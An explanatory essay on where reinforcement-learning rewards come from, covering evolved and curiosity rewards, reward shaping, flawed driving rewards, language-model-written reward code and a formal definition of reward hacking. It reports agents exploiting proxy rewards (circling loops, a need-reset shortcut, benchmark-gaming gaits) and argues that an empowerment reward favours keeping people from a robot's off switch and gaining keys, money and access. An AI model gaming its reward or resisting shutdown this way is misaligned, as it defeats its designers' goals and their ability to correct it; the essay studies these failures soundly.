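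Subtracting a penalty for each breakage doesn't solve the problem. On days when the robot works, the owner's best plan is to pick the fast or slow route with equal probability, which averages 2 deliveries and 0.5 breakages. But the fast route earns more reward every day if the penalty is below 2, and the slow route does if it is above 2. At exactly 2 the routes earn the same, so the robot has no reason to stay within the limit. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make the same argument about an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget.

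Some failures are easier to repair. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues, showed that Markov reward can't express some tasks, even in very small worlds. For example, a designer might want an agent to take different actions in two states without caring which action goes with which state. Markov reward can't express this because the reward for the latest step can't depend on what the agent does in the other state. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth condition, and note that later work resolved it by constructing a richer state.

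Completeness causes a different problem, because a designer may have no view to express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare. Writing a Markov reward function forces a comparison anyway. The robot's owner may never have considered how much of the baby's sleep a clean kitchen is worth, but any reward that covers both implies an exchange rate, and the robot will act on that rate even if the owner would have rejected it.

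Michael DeWeese, another participant in the discussion Hadi summarised, defended using one scale. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly the chemical dopamine, that covers experiences as different as eating an apple and walking on a beach. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts that limited brains use. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish people's goals from their often irrational behaviour. Either defence might show that the reward hypothesis holds for people, but a designer would still have to discover how much each experience counts relative to the others before specifying a reward.

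These results matter for the source of reward because they convert one description of a goal into another. Bowling and colleagues' efficient algorithm constructs the reward and the discount from a preference relation. The algorithms in the 2021 paper take a task and an environment, determine whether a reward function can capture the task in that environment, and return one if it exists. Given only the dock world's transition probabilities, neither method could determine whether the goal is the kitchen or the beach.

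Hamidi asked Abel about this after the talk. According to Hadi, Abel answered that whether rewards can express preferences is a separate question from where the preferences come from, although the two are related. Someone who accepts the five axioms can still ask how the mechanism that produces rewards came to satisfy them. In a company that builds robots, that mechanism might be a few engineers working to a deadline, and we have no particular reason to expect them to have a consistent ranking of everything the robot might do.

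### How far the replies succeed

One reply to critics who say that someone must supply the reward is that people are part of the environment, so their feedback comes from the environment too. This is correct under the formal definition, which counts everything except the decision-maker as environment. But a person still has to give the feedback, as the critics say.

Adding the owner to the description of the world doesn't supply a reward either. Suppose the description includes the fact that she presses a green button whenever she finds the kitchen clean. This fact is consistent with a reward of +1 for each press, a reward of −1, or a reward that ignores the button. Somebody still has to connect the button to the learner and decide what reward each press gives.

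The reply does correct a simplification in the critics' account. The manufacturer chooses the button as the reward channel, but once the robot is sold, its owner decides from day to day what to reward, including in situations the manufacturer never imagined.

A person's feedback may depend on how the robot treats her. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* calls a process for learning a reward function "uninfluenceable" if the function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. This is a stronger and more useful sense of reward coming from the environment, because the agent can't gain by tricking the people it learns from. A designer has to build this property into the learning process, since drawing people as part of the environment in a diagram doesn't achieve it.

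Researchers still have a good reason to treat reward as part of the environment. Mathewson notes that an external reward lets them compare several agents fairly against one standard, which they can't do if each agent has its own. This argument for the convention holds equally well when a person wrote the standard.

The example of animals is a stronger reply. A squirrel has rewards that no designer wrote, and Mathewson accepts that some form of reinforcement learning probably existed before people did. So not all reward requires a designer. But the critics' argument concerns built agents, and animals support its claim that the environment underdetermines reward. What is good for an owl may be fatal for a mouse, even though both live in the same wood, where the same movements lead to the same encounters.

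Hamidi and Deacon note that in artificial intelligence research the engineer provides the reward function, while accounts of biological learning ultimately attribute motivation to evolution. Some theories derive an animal's reward from its need to keep quantities such as temperature and acidity within survivable limits, but Hamidi and Deacon point out that these theories still rely on evolution to explain the limits. An animal is born with the results of evolution, while a newly built robot has nothing equivalent unless somebody provides a substitute.

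Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution to survival. This is less convincing than their argument about risk, because the axiom only requires a single agent to rank its own possible histories. A squirrel can do that without ranking itself against grass.

A third reply, which succeeds, is that the reward-is-enough thesis is about ability and can leave the choice of reward open. Slides from McGill University describe the 2021 paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single overarching formulation of the problem. They also note that different agents may pursue different goals, which nothing in the critics' argument contradicts.

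A small change to the dock world shows how both sides can be right. We add a locked gate in front of the dock. It takes one step to open and leads to both the kitchen and the beach. The best policy is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under either reward function, and the robot will learn to open the gate under either one. It needs that skill because of the environment, and the reward determines where it goes afterwards.

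Some researchers go further and say that any reward will do for studying algorithms, so its source isn't their concern. Mathewson replies that they can't claim an algorithm works for every reward if they have tested it only on rewards they designed themselves. He also thinks this attitude encourages work on rewards that are unlikely to occur in the real world. His objection is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't refute a theorem that holds for all reward functions.

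*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a later passage by Silver and Sutton, who repeat that one reward may be enough for broad ability. They acknowledge, however, that pursuing a single measured signal does not appear, on the surface, to give users an AI they can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

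## Can evolution or curiosity supply a reward without a designer?

Animals have rewards that nobody designed. Researchers have tried to give machines rewards without writing one for each task. Some imitate evolution, searching through many reward functions for those that produce successful agents. Others give the agent a general drive, such as curiosity, that can operate in any environment.

### How evolution can produce a reward

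In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) divide the formal environment into the world outside an animal and the systems inside its body, such as the dopamine system. They place the source of reward in the internal systems, which evolution shaped through reproductive success.

Hunger and thirst are obvious products of this process, and curiosity is a less obvious one. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motives are either bodily needs or habits learned by association with those needs, so a monkey would explore only because exploring had once led to food. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues reviewed the evidence against this view in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Rhesus monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles that earn them nothing, and rats cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. Children explore very soon after birth, before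 they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. A learned association also fades unless the animal keeps getting the food, whereas the appeal of exploring lasts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore is innate and a product of evolution.

Their definition of an optimal reward turns this history into a search problem. It uses a fitness function F, which gives a score to an agent's whole life history, h. To evaluate one candidate reward function r, an experimenter does the following:

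1. Draw a world W at random from a distribution of worlds, P.
2. Let an agent A, with a fixed learning algorithm, live in W and learn from r.
3. Compute the fitness F(h) of the resulting life.
4. Repeat in many worlds and take the average.

The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where W ~ P and h is the life of A(r) in W

R is the set of reward functions the agent can compute. The member of R that gives reward exactly when fitness rises is often not the best one, though we might expect it to be.

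### The hungry-thirsty experiment

In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid, which barriers divide into four connected areas. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ from world to world. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a 0.1 chance of returning at each step. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it's thirsty.

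Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Each gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and the agents lived for 75,000 steps. The best function they found had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When a hungry agent drinks, its reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 per step, an improvement of 0.04, although drinking itself adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Under some other functions, agents were thirsty much less often but spent so much effort on water that they ate too little. The higher reward for being fed and thirsty seems odd, but Singh and colleagues left fed states out when they measured the thirst penalty because agents are so rarely fed.

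The penalty helps because it gives the agent feedback as soon as it drinks. An agent rewarded only for food has to work out, from occasional meals, that visiting the water several moves earlier made the meal possible. An agent with the penalty still has to learn the way from the water to the food, since that differs between worlds. But the need for water is the same in all of them, so it can go into the reward.

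The agent's own limitations can matter more than its environment. In the 2010 paper, an agent looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats one, a new worm appears in a different corridor, and the agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Singh and colleagues gave the agent a planning method that wrongly assumes its current observation contains everything relevant, so the agent keeps expecting food where it found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random averaged 60.5. With the best reward, the planning agent averaged 408.7.

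That reward was a weighted sum:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 if that was on the previous step (c = 1) and close to its maximum if it was a hundred steps ago. The agent therefore keeps checking corridors it hasn't visited lately, despite its faulty beliefs about where the worms are.

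A better planner wouldn't need this correction. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Rewards for eating and sex are useful to agents that lack that understanding. The search fits the reward to a particular learner, so if an engineer later installs a more capable one, the old reward may make it waste time in empty corridors.

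### Hunger as distance from a set point

The hungry-thirsty agent has only two yes-or-no needs. Real bodies have to keep many quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as movement towards the body's set points, the ideal values of those quantities. They first define a drive D, which grows as the body's state h moves away from its set points h*:

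D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for eating, drinking or anything else is then the drop in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m control how sharply the drive grows. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal lacks 3 units of water and nothing else. Its drive is 9. One unit of water lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5, and a second unit lowers it to 1, for a reward of 3. Drinking past the set point increases the drive again, so the reward becomes negative. If the animal also lacks 4 units of food, the first unit of water earns it only about 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar patterns in real animals: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

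An animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, provided it discounts the future. The reason is visible if we write out the return, with D₀ for the drive at the start:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the largest return by keeping all the later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the first drive and the last. An animal that almost freezes and then warms up would do as well as one that stayed warm throughout.

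Digestion is too slow to teach an animal which action brought the food, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate a meal's effect from its taste and smell. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The animal would overestimate how much good the saccharin will do and be rewarded for an improvement that doesn't happen.

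An engineer can give a robot set points for battery charge and motor temperature, and the robot may then learn to look after itself. To make it look after a kitchen, the engineer would have to add a set point for cleanliness and decide how much a dirty floor matters compared with a low battery.

### Who chooses the fitness measure?

Evolution could only favour rewards that worked in the environments where animals lived and reproduced. If evolution linked sweetness with energy, it did so before anyone had made saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. A search over reward functions has the same limitation, because it selects for success in the worlds the experimenter includes in P.

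The experimenter must also choose F. Nobody computes a fitness score for squirrels; those with more surviving offspring leave more copies of their genes. In the hungry-thirsty world, an automatic search found the reward, but Singh and colleagues chose to define fitness as the number of steps without hunger. They note in the 2010 paper that they could just as well have replaced eating with procreation in their abstract problem. If they had counted steps without thirst instead, the search would have favoured agents that stayed near the water.

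Hamidi and Deacon describe open-ended evolutionary algorithms that have no fitness function. They check only whether a candidate is viable and never rank the viable ones, but a programmer still has to write the viability test. A programmer could go further and let programs compete to copy themselves, with no test except whether copies survive. This would favor programs that are good at spreading, and there's no reason to expect them to be good for people as well. Shepherds got useful dogs from natural reproduction by choosing which dogs had puppies.

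Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that selection might happen inside a single brain, with patterns of neural activity competing and copying themselves within a lifetime. Some of those patterns could be reward functions. An agent built this way might form new goals long after its designers finished building it, which would make its rewards harder to inspect before deployment.

The early experiments found rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which is impractical for anything large. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce the reward instead. An agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns only from the network's output. The researchers then adjust the network in the direction that would have raised the agent's total task reward over its lifetime, and start again with a new agent. Because the network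 receives the agent's history, it can reward visits to unexplored rooms at first and stop rewarding them later.

In one test, an agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place throughout its lifetime. Although nobody had programmed curiosity into it, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new locations until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there on every later attempt. Standard curiosity bonuses kept the agent exploring even after it had found the goal. In another test, two objects exchanged their values every 250 attempts, and the learned reward began to discourage the agent's current habit a few attempts before each exchange, when exploration was about to become useful again.

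The learned reward also helped agents it hadn't been trained with, including agents that used a different learning algorithm and agents whose controls Zheng and colleagues had changed by swapping left with right and up with down. Two methods that transfer a learned policy did badly with the swapped controls. One of them had done better than the learned reward under the original controls, because its agents already knew how to get around. Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it.

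But the network learned what the agent should do from the task reward, which Zheng and colleagues describe as capturing the designer's preferences. If the designer had put the task reward on a different object, the same procedure would have produced curiosity that helps the agent reach that object. A mistake in the task reward would therefore carry over into the learned reward, where it might be harder to find because the rule is spread over the network's weights.

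### What counts as curiosity

Curiosity bonuses avoid evolution's long search through simulated lives. A programmer writes one general-purpose reward that the agent can use in any world it can observe.

- **Prediction error.** The agent trains a model, f, to predict what it will observe after each action, and gets a larger reward the more wrong the prediction is: r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², where s′ is what it actually observes next. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the agent sees (0, 1), the reward is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. As the model improves, familiar events stop giving reward and the agent moves on.
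- **Novelty counts.** The agent gets a reward for reaching a state, and the reward shrinks with each visit, for example as 1/√n on the nth visit. When there are too many states to keep a tally, a learned model estimates how familiar each one is.
- **Learning progress.** The reward is the amount by which the agent's predictions get better. Something already predictable gives no reward, and neither does something that will never be predictable. Sutton's proposed reward for a growing understanding of the world is close to this.
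- **Empowerment.** The reward measures how much the agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, an agent that can reach eight different states within some fixed number of steps has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Behind a locked door it might reach only two, which is 1 bit.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching something random. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random pictures. No model can predict the next picture, so the error stays high however long the agent watches, and the agent has no reason to leave. Researchers ran into this problem soon after they began using prediction error as a reward in the early 1990s.

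In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward from the task. The agents learned to play many Atari games and to keep up rallies in two-player Pong. The researchers then put a noisy television in a maze, whose channel the agent could change. The television drastically slowed learning, although with enough training some agents still came to reach the maze's own reward consistently.

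Whether the agent could change the TV channel mattered. One method in the study compares only the features of an observation that help reveal which action the agent took, so it should ignore noise the agent can't influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that giving the agent a remote control defeats this protection, because the random pictures then depend on the agent's actions.

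A television is also a fairly mild obstacle, since its randomness is easy to recognise. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfectly regular event can look random to an agent with a weak model or a partial view. A robot that can't see a washing machine's timer might watch the machine indefinitely because it keeps failing to predict what the machine will do next.

### What later methods changed

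Researchers have since tried several ways to stop the television from attracting the agent. In random network distillation, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2018, the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for its current observation instead of predicting the next observation. That output involves no chance, so a picture stops producing reward once the agent has seen it often enough. A television with an endless supply of new pictures could still attract the agent.

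*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes two further methods. The first measures an observation's novelty by how hard it is to reach from observations the agent already remembers, so changing the TV channel adds little novelty. The second method rewards actions that cause large changes in the agent's representation of the world, and reduces the reward for states the agent keeps returning to within an attempt.

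*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for reducing its cumulative prediction error. It also tests older methods on a 30-by-30 grid, where half the squares behave predictably and each of the others shows 200 random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, one of two curiosity rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 left an average error of 7.11 on the predictable squares, about the same as the unavoidable error of 7.07 on the random ones. Schmidhuber's other reward brought the error on the predictable squares down to 2.94. Both rewards are based on the idea that an agent should seek out what it doesn't yet understand, but their results differed so much that choosing between them is a substantial design decision.

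*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the television-watcher as a case of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the bonus but fails at what the bonus was for. It proposes rewarding changes in prediction error instead of the error itself. If Φ is the current error, the bonus becomes γΦ(next) − Φ(now). The agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses reward when it looks away. While it watches, the bonus is slightly negative. With an error of 7 and γ at 0.99, it is 6.93 − 7 = −0.07 per step.

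Bonuses of this form are attractive because, in the standard theory, they don't change which policies are best, so the designer's task reward still determines the goal. Singh and colleagues saw this as a limitation. Their worm-hunting agent needed to keep exploring for its entire life, because with its faulty model the best policy it could find under the eating reward was a bad one. Making up for such a fault permanently requires a bonus that can change the goal, and that bonus may also lead the agent away from what the designer wanted.

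### Competence without a purpose for people

Suppose a household robot is rewarded only for curiosity. It would probably learn a lot about the house, including how the stove works and where the family keeps its tools. It could use that knowledge to cook dinner, but it would have no reason to cook once it could predict how food cooks. If curiosity is measured by prediction error, a falling plate might give the robot more reward than a clean one until it learned how plates break. People would also interest it because they are hard to predict, and it could get new reactions by provoking them.

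Burda and colleagues explain curiosity's success in video games partly by the way people design them. Levels guide the player from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for novelty tends to make progress. A house isn't arranged like that, and the family may want the robot to do the same dull job every morning and stay out of most cupboards.

A more serious concern is that a reward for empowerment alone favours keeping people away from a robot's off switch, if the robot's model of the world includes the switch. Switching the robot off leaves it with only one possible future, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The same reward favours having keys, money and access to other machines, whether or not anyone wants the robot to have them. A designer could add terms for obedience and privacy, but would then be specifying a reward again.

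Curiosity can still help a designer who already has a goal. For example, a curiosity bonus sends the kitchen robot to look inside unfamiliar cupboards. But somebody has to choose the goal and decide when the bonus should stop.

### Drives found by search, and a free reset

A search might still find drives that are more robust than those people write by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint from November 2026, tested this using only small grid worlds. Metoyer had earlier hand-written a reward based on satiation, and found that agents stopped solving their task when they had an easy action that reset their needs. The new experiments tested whether a reward selected by search would avoid this failure, and whether it would help on a task outside the search.

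Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or toggling a door or box. Every need started at 0.5. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward was a drop in drive:

r = V(before) − V(after), with V = Σ wₖhₖ²

Here hₖ is the level of a need and wₖ is its weight. Each need also had a refill rate and an amount by which its event relieved it, so a candidate consisted of twelve numbers. This is a far smaller space than language models have when they write reward code. The agents received this reward on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task.

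Metoyer compared an evolutionary method, which samples new candidates around earlier successes, with plain random sampling. Each method tried 120 candidates, and Metoyer trained agents with each candidate three times on each of two tasks, for 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then used another 120 runs to re-test the three best candidates from each method and choose the winners. Metoyer published the search protocol and planned tests before the first run, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

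The main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. An agent scores near 1 if it succeeds early and consistently. The table gives the average over 20 runs, each with a different random seed. A run counts as solved if its success rate averages at least 0.9 at the end of training.

| Reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) | Held-out runs solved |
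|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Task plus novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Task only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed satiation | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

On the held-out task, the reward from the evolutionary search beat the three comparators that Metoyer had registered: the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the winner of the random search. This is evidence that drives selected on some tasks can help on another, though it comes from only one held-out task. The evidence for evolutionary search over random sampling is weaker, because its winner showed no registered advantage on the two tasks used in the search.

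The hand-designed reward did much better on the held-out task, KeyCorridor, at least partly because it contained knowledge about that task. Metoyer had set it to respond there only to picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start, while the searched reward responded to the first door of any kind. In KeyCorridor the agent has to open an ordinary door to get the key, so the searched reward for opening doors may have run out before the agent reached the locked one. Metoyer suggests this explanation but did not test it, and the hand-designed reward also differed in having a door need that refilled. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, it scored well below the searched reward.

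Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the evolutionary winner and added a free action that set all four needs to zero. Mean area fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and solved runs fell from 20 to 4. The agents with the reset also scored lower than agents trained on the task reward alone, which had a mean area of 0.286, although that comparison used different seeds and wasn't one of the registered tests.

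The formula explains much of the damage. With every need at 0.5, the winner's starting drive is about 0.640. An agent can collect at most that much from these needs in one attempt, and a reset on the first step collects all of it. Three of the four needs never refill, so after the reset, picking up the key and opening the door bring no further reward from the drives. Agents with the reset collected an average drive reward of 0.637 per attempt, slightly more than the 0.592 that agents without it earned by exploring and handling objects.

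However, the agents weren't pressing the button compulsively. Late in training they used it on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour also stayed much closer to random than that of agents without the reset. Metoyer therefore gives more weight to the fall in learning than to the number of presses. The result covers one reward, one task and one learning algorithm, with no penalty for resetting, so it doesn't show how often searched rewards would fail in this way elsewhere.

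Selection alone gave no protection because the reset didn't exist during the search, so a reward vulnerable to it lost no fitness. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the worlds used to compare candidate rewards. Someone would still have to foresee them, which is much of what makes writing a reward by hand difficult.

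## How reliably can people write a reward function by hand?

The simplest reward to write is 1 when the agent finishes the task and 0 at every other step. Researchers call this a sparse reward. It matches the designer's objective closely, but the agent learns slowly from it, because an agent that begins by acting at random may almost never finish. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

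### Paying a robot to walk in circles

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger five steps away. Its designer gives it +1 for each step towards the charger and 0 for each step away. Walking straight there earns 5. Stepping forward and back earns 1 per round trip, so a robot that does this for 200 steps earns 100. Without a time limit or discounting, it can go on earning forever. Adding a reward of 50 for arriving wouldn't help, since 55 is still less than 100.

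Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe this kind of circling as a common loophole. They dislike calling it "reward hacking" because the agent is correctly optimising a flawed reward. Google DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than to the learning algorithm.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this shaping reward to the task's own reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

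F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential Φ is minus the number of steps to the charger, and γ is 1. Moving from three steps away to two earns −2 − (−3) = +1, and moving back earns −3 − (−2) = −1, so the loop now nets zero. The only difference from the first reward is that a step away subtracts 1. On a longer route, the potentials in between also cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). The robot therefore earns the same shaping reward of 5 on every route from its starting point to the charger, and only the task's own reward can make one route better than another.

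If γ is below 1, the shaping rewards around a single loop may not sum to exactly zero. But if the potentials are bounded, the discounted shaping rewards over an endless run sum to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the best policies don't change. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0, as the charger has here.

The guarantee preserves the designer's original reward even if that reward is wrong, and it doesn't help the designer choose a potential that will speed up learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies rewards written by a teacher who already knows the best policy and the value of each state, but a designer who knew that much would often have little need for reinforcement learning.

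### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. The reviewers examined ten papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. Eight of these used shaping, but none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

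Nine of the ten provided enough information to compare a car that stays safely parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total. This is an easy mistake to make. For example, if a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 10 for a collision, crashing after 5 kilometres earns 50 − 10 = 40, while staying parked earns 0.

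The reviewers also calculated how much risk each reward function tolerated. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If the total reward for a drive is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing, the car should set off whenever its chance of arriving is above 50%. A designer who wanted at least 1,000 safe trips for every crash would have to raise the penalty for crashing to 10,000.

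Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would, and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The papers are also too old, and too far from commercial development, to be good evidence about the cars companies build now.

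A practical reason for a small collision penalty is that, if the penalty is large from the start, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward has the right risk tolerance.

All eight research teams that told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the terms and their weights until the trained car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they found no blatant loopholes. But trial and error also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows how the same reward will work with others.

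### Experts and a reward with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) investigated how much this matters. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then ran experiments in Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world, where an agent has to drink before it can eat, and limited each attempt to 200 steps. The reward function again consists of four numbers, and success is still the number of steps the agent spends without hunger.

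Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some that did well under one setting did badly under another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings. Singh and colleagues had deliberately searched for rewards that suited a particular learner, but a designer who works by trial and error may fit the reward to one learner without noticing.

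Next, Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the four numbers. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to their other choices, meaning that a different reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from the task.

The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer chooses the sensible-looking rewards of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent can then earn more by never eating. If food and water are six moves apart, a round trip takes about 23 steps: ten eating before thirst returns, six walking to the water, one drinking and six walking back. The trip averages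 about 0.30 per step, even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way back. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.35.

It's hard to say how often experts make such mistakes in real projects. A robot's reward usually has many more terms than this one, but a company can also spend months testing it. The study does show that experts can make these mistakes even in a very small world.

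Later work has tried to give designers better tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a measure of reward alignment with 11 practitioners, who had to choose reward functions that satisfied another person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers tuning rewards by hand and learning them.

### Language models that write reward code

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, uses one to write reward functions as short Python programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares Eureka with its successors. One round of Eureka on a task where a robot has to press a button goes as follows:

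1. The language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulated environment, and writes eight reward functions. It doesn't see the reward function that comes with the environment.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward function for a million steps.
3. The system ranks the policies by their benchmark score. In this round the best succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
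4. The language model receives feedback on how each part of the best reward function changed during training, and writes an improved version.

This automates the writing, training and revision, but somebody still has to describe the task and supply the score in step 3. For Eureka, the people who built the benchmark supply the score. A later system, REvolve, asks people which behaviour they prefer, and another, RDA, uses a vision-language model to rate from images how well the policy completed the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that machine-written rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but a person usually wrote the score used in such comparisons.

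The researchers compared six systems on four collections of simulated tasks, with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of the four, and none of the other systems was consistently better than the rest. Of the 30 individual design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because most of the programs are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts the weights. In the driving papers, researchers had also adjusted weights, but by hand.

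The researchers then built two systems of their own that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the benchmark's reward, and ERA-U uses a vision-language model's ratings. They came first and second overall, so a model's ratings can apparently replace much of the written score, at least when the systems are compared using that same score.

Two of the paper's authors therefore watched videos of the trained policies. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as well, which suggests that the benchmark's reward is flawed. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons,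 roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A judge that sees only images may miss this, because force isn't visible. Human ratings of task completion correlated well with benchmark scores on simpler robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on HumanoidBench (0.26). The study had only two raters, both of them authors, though few people would accept hopping backwards as walking.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

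One might still hope to find a proxy reward that is simpler than the designer's objective but never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the expected return J under the proxy but decreases it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

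Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it alone.

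This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The first policy earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. The second earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy that seemed safe is now hackable.

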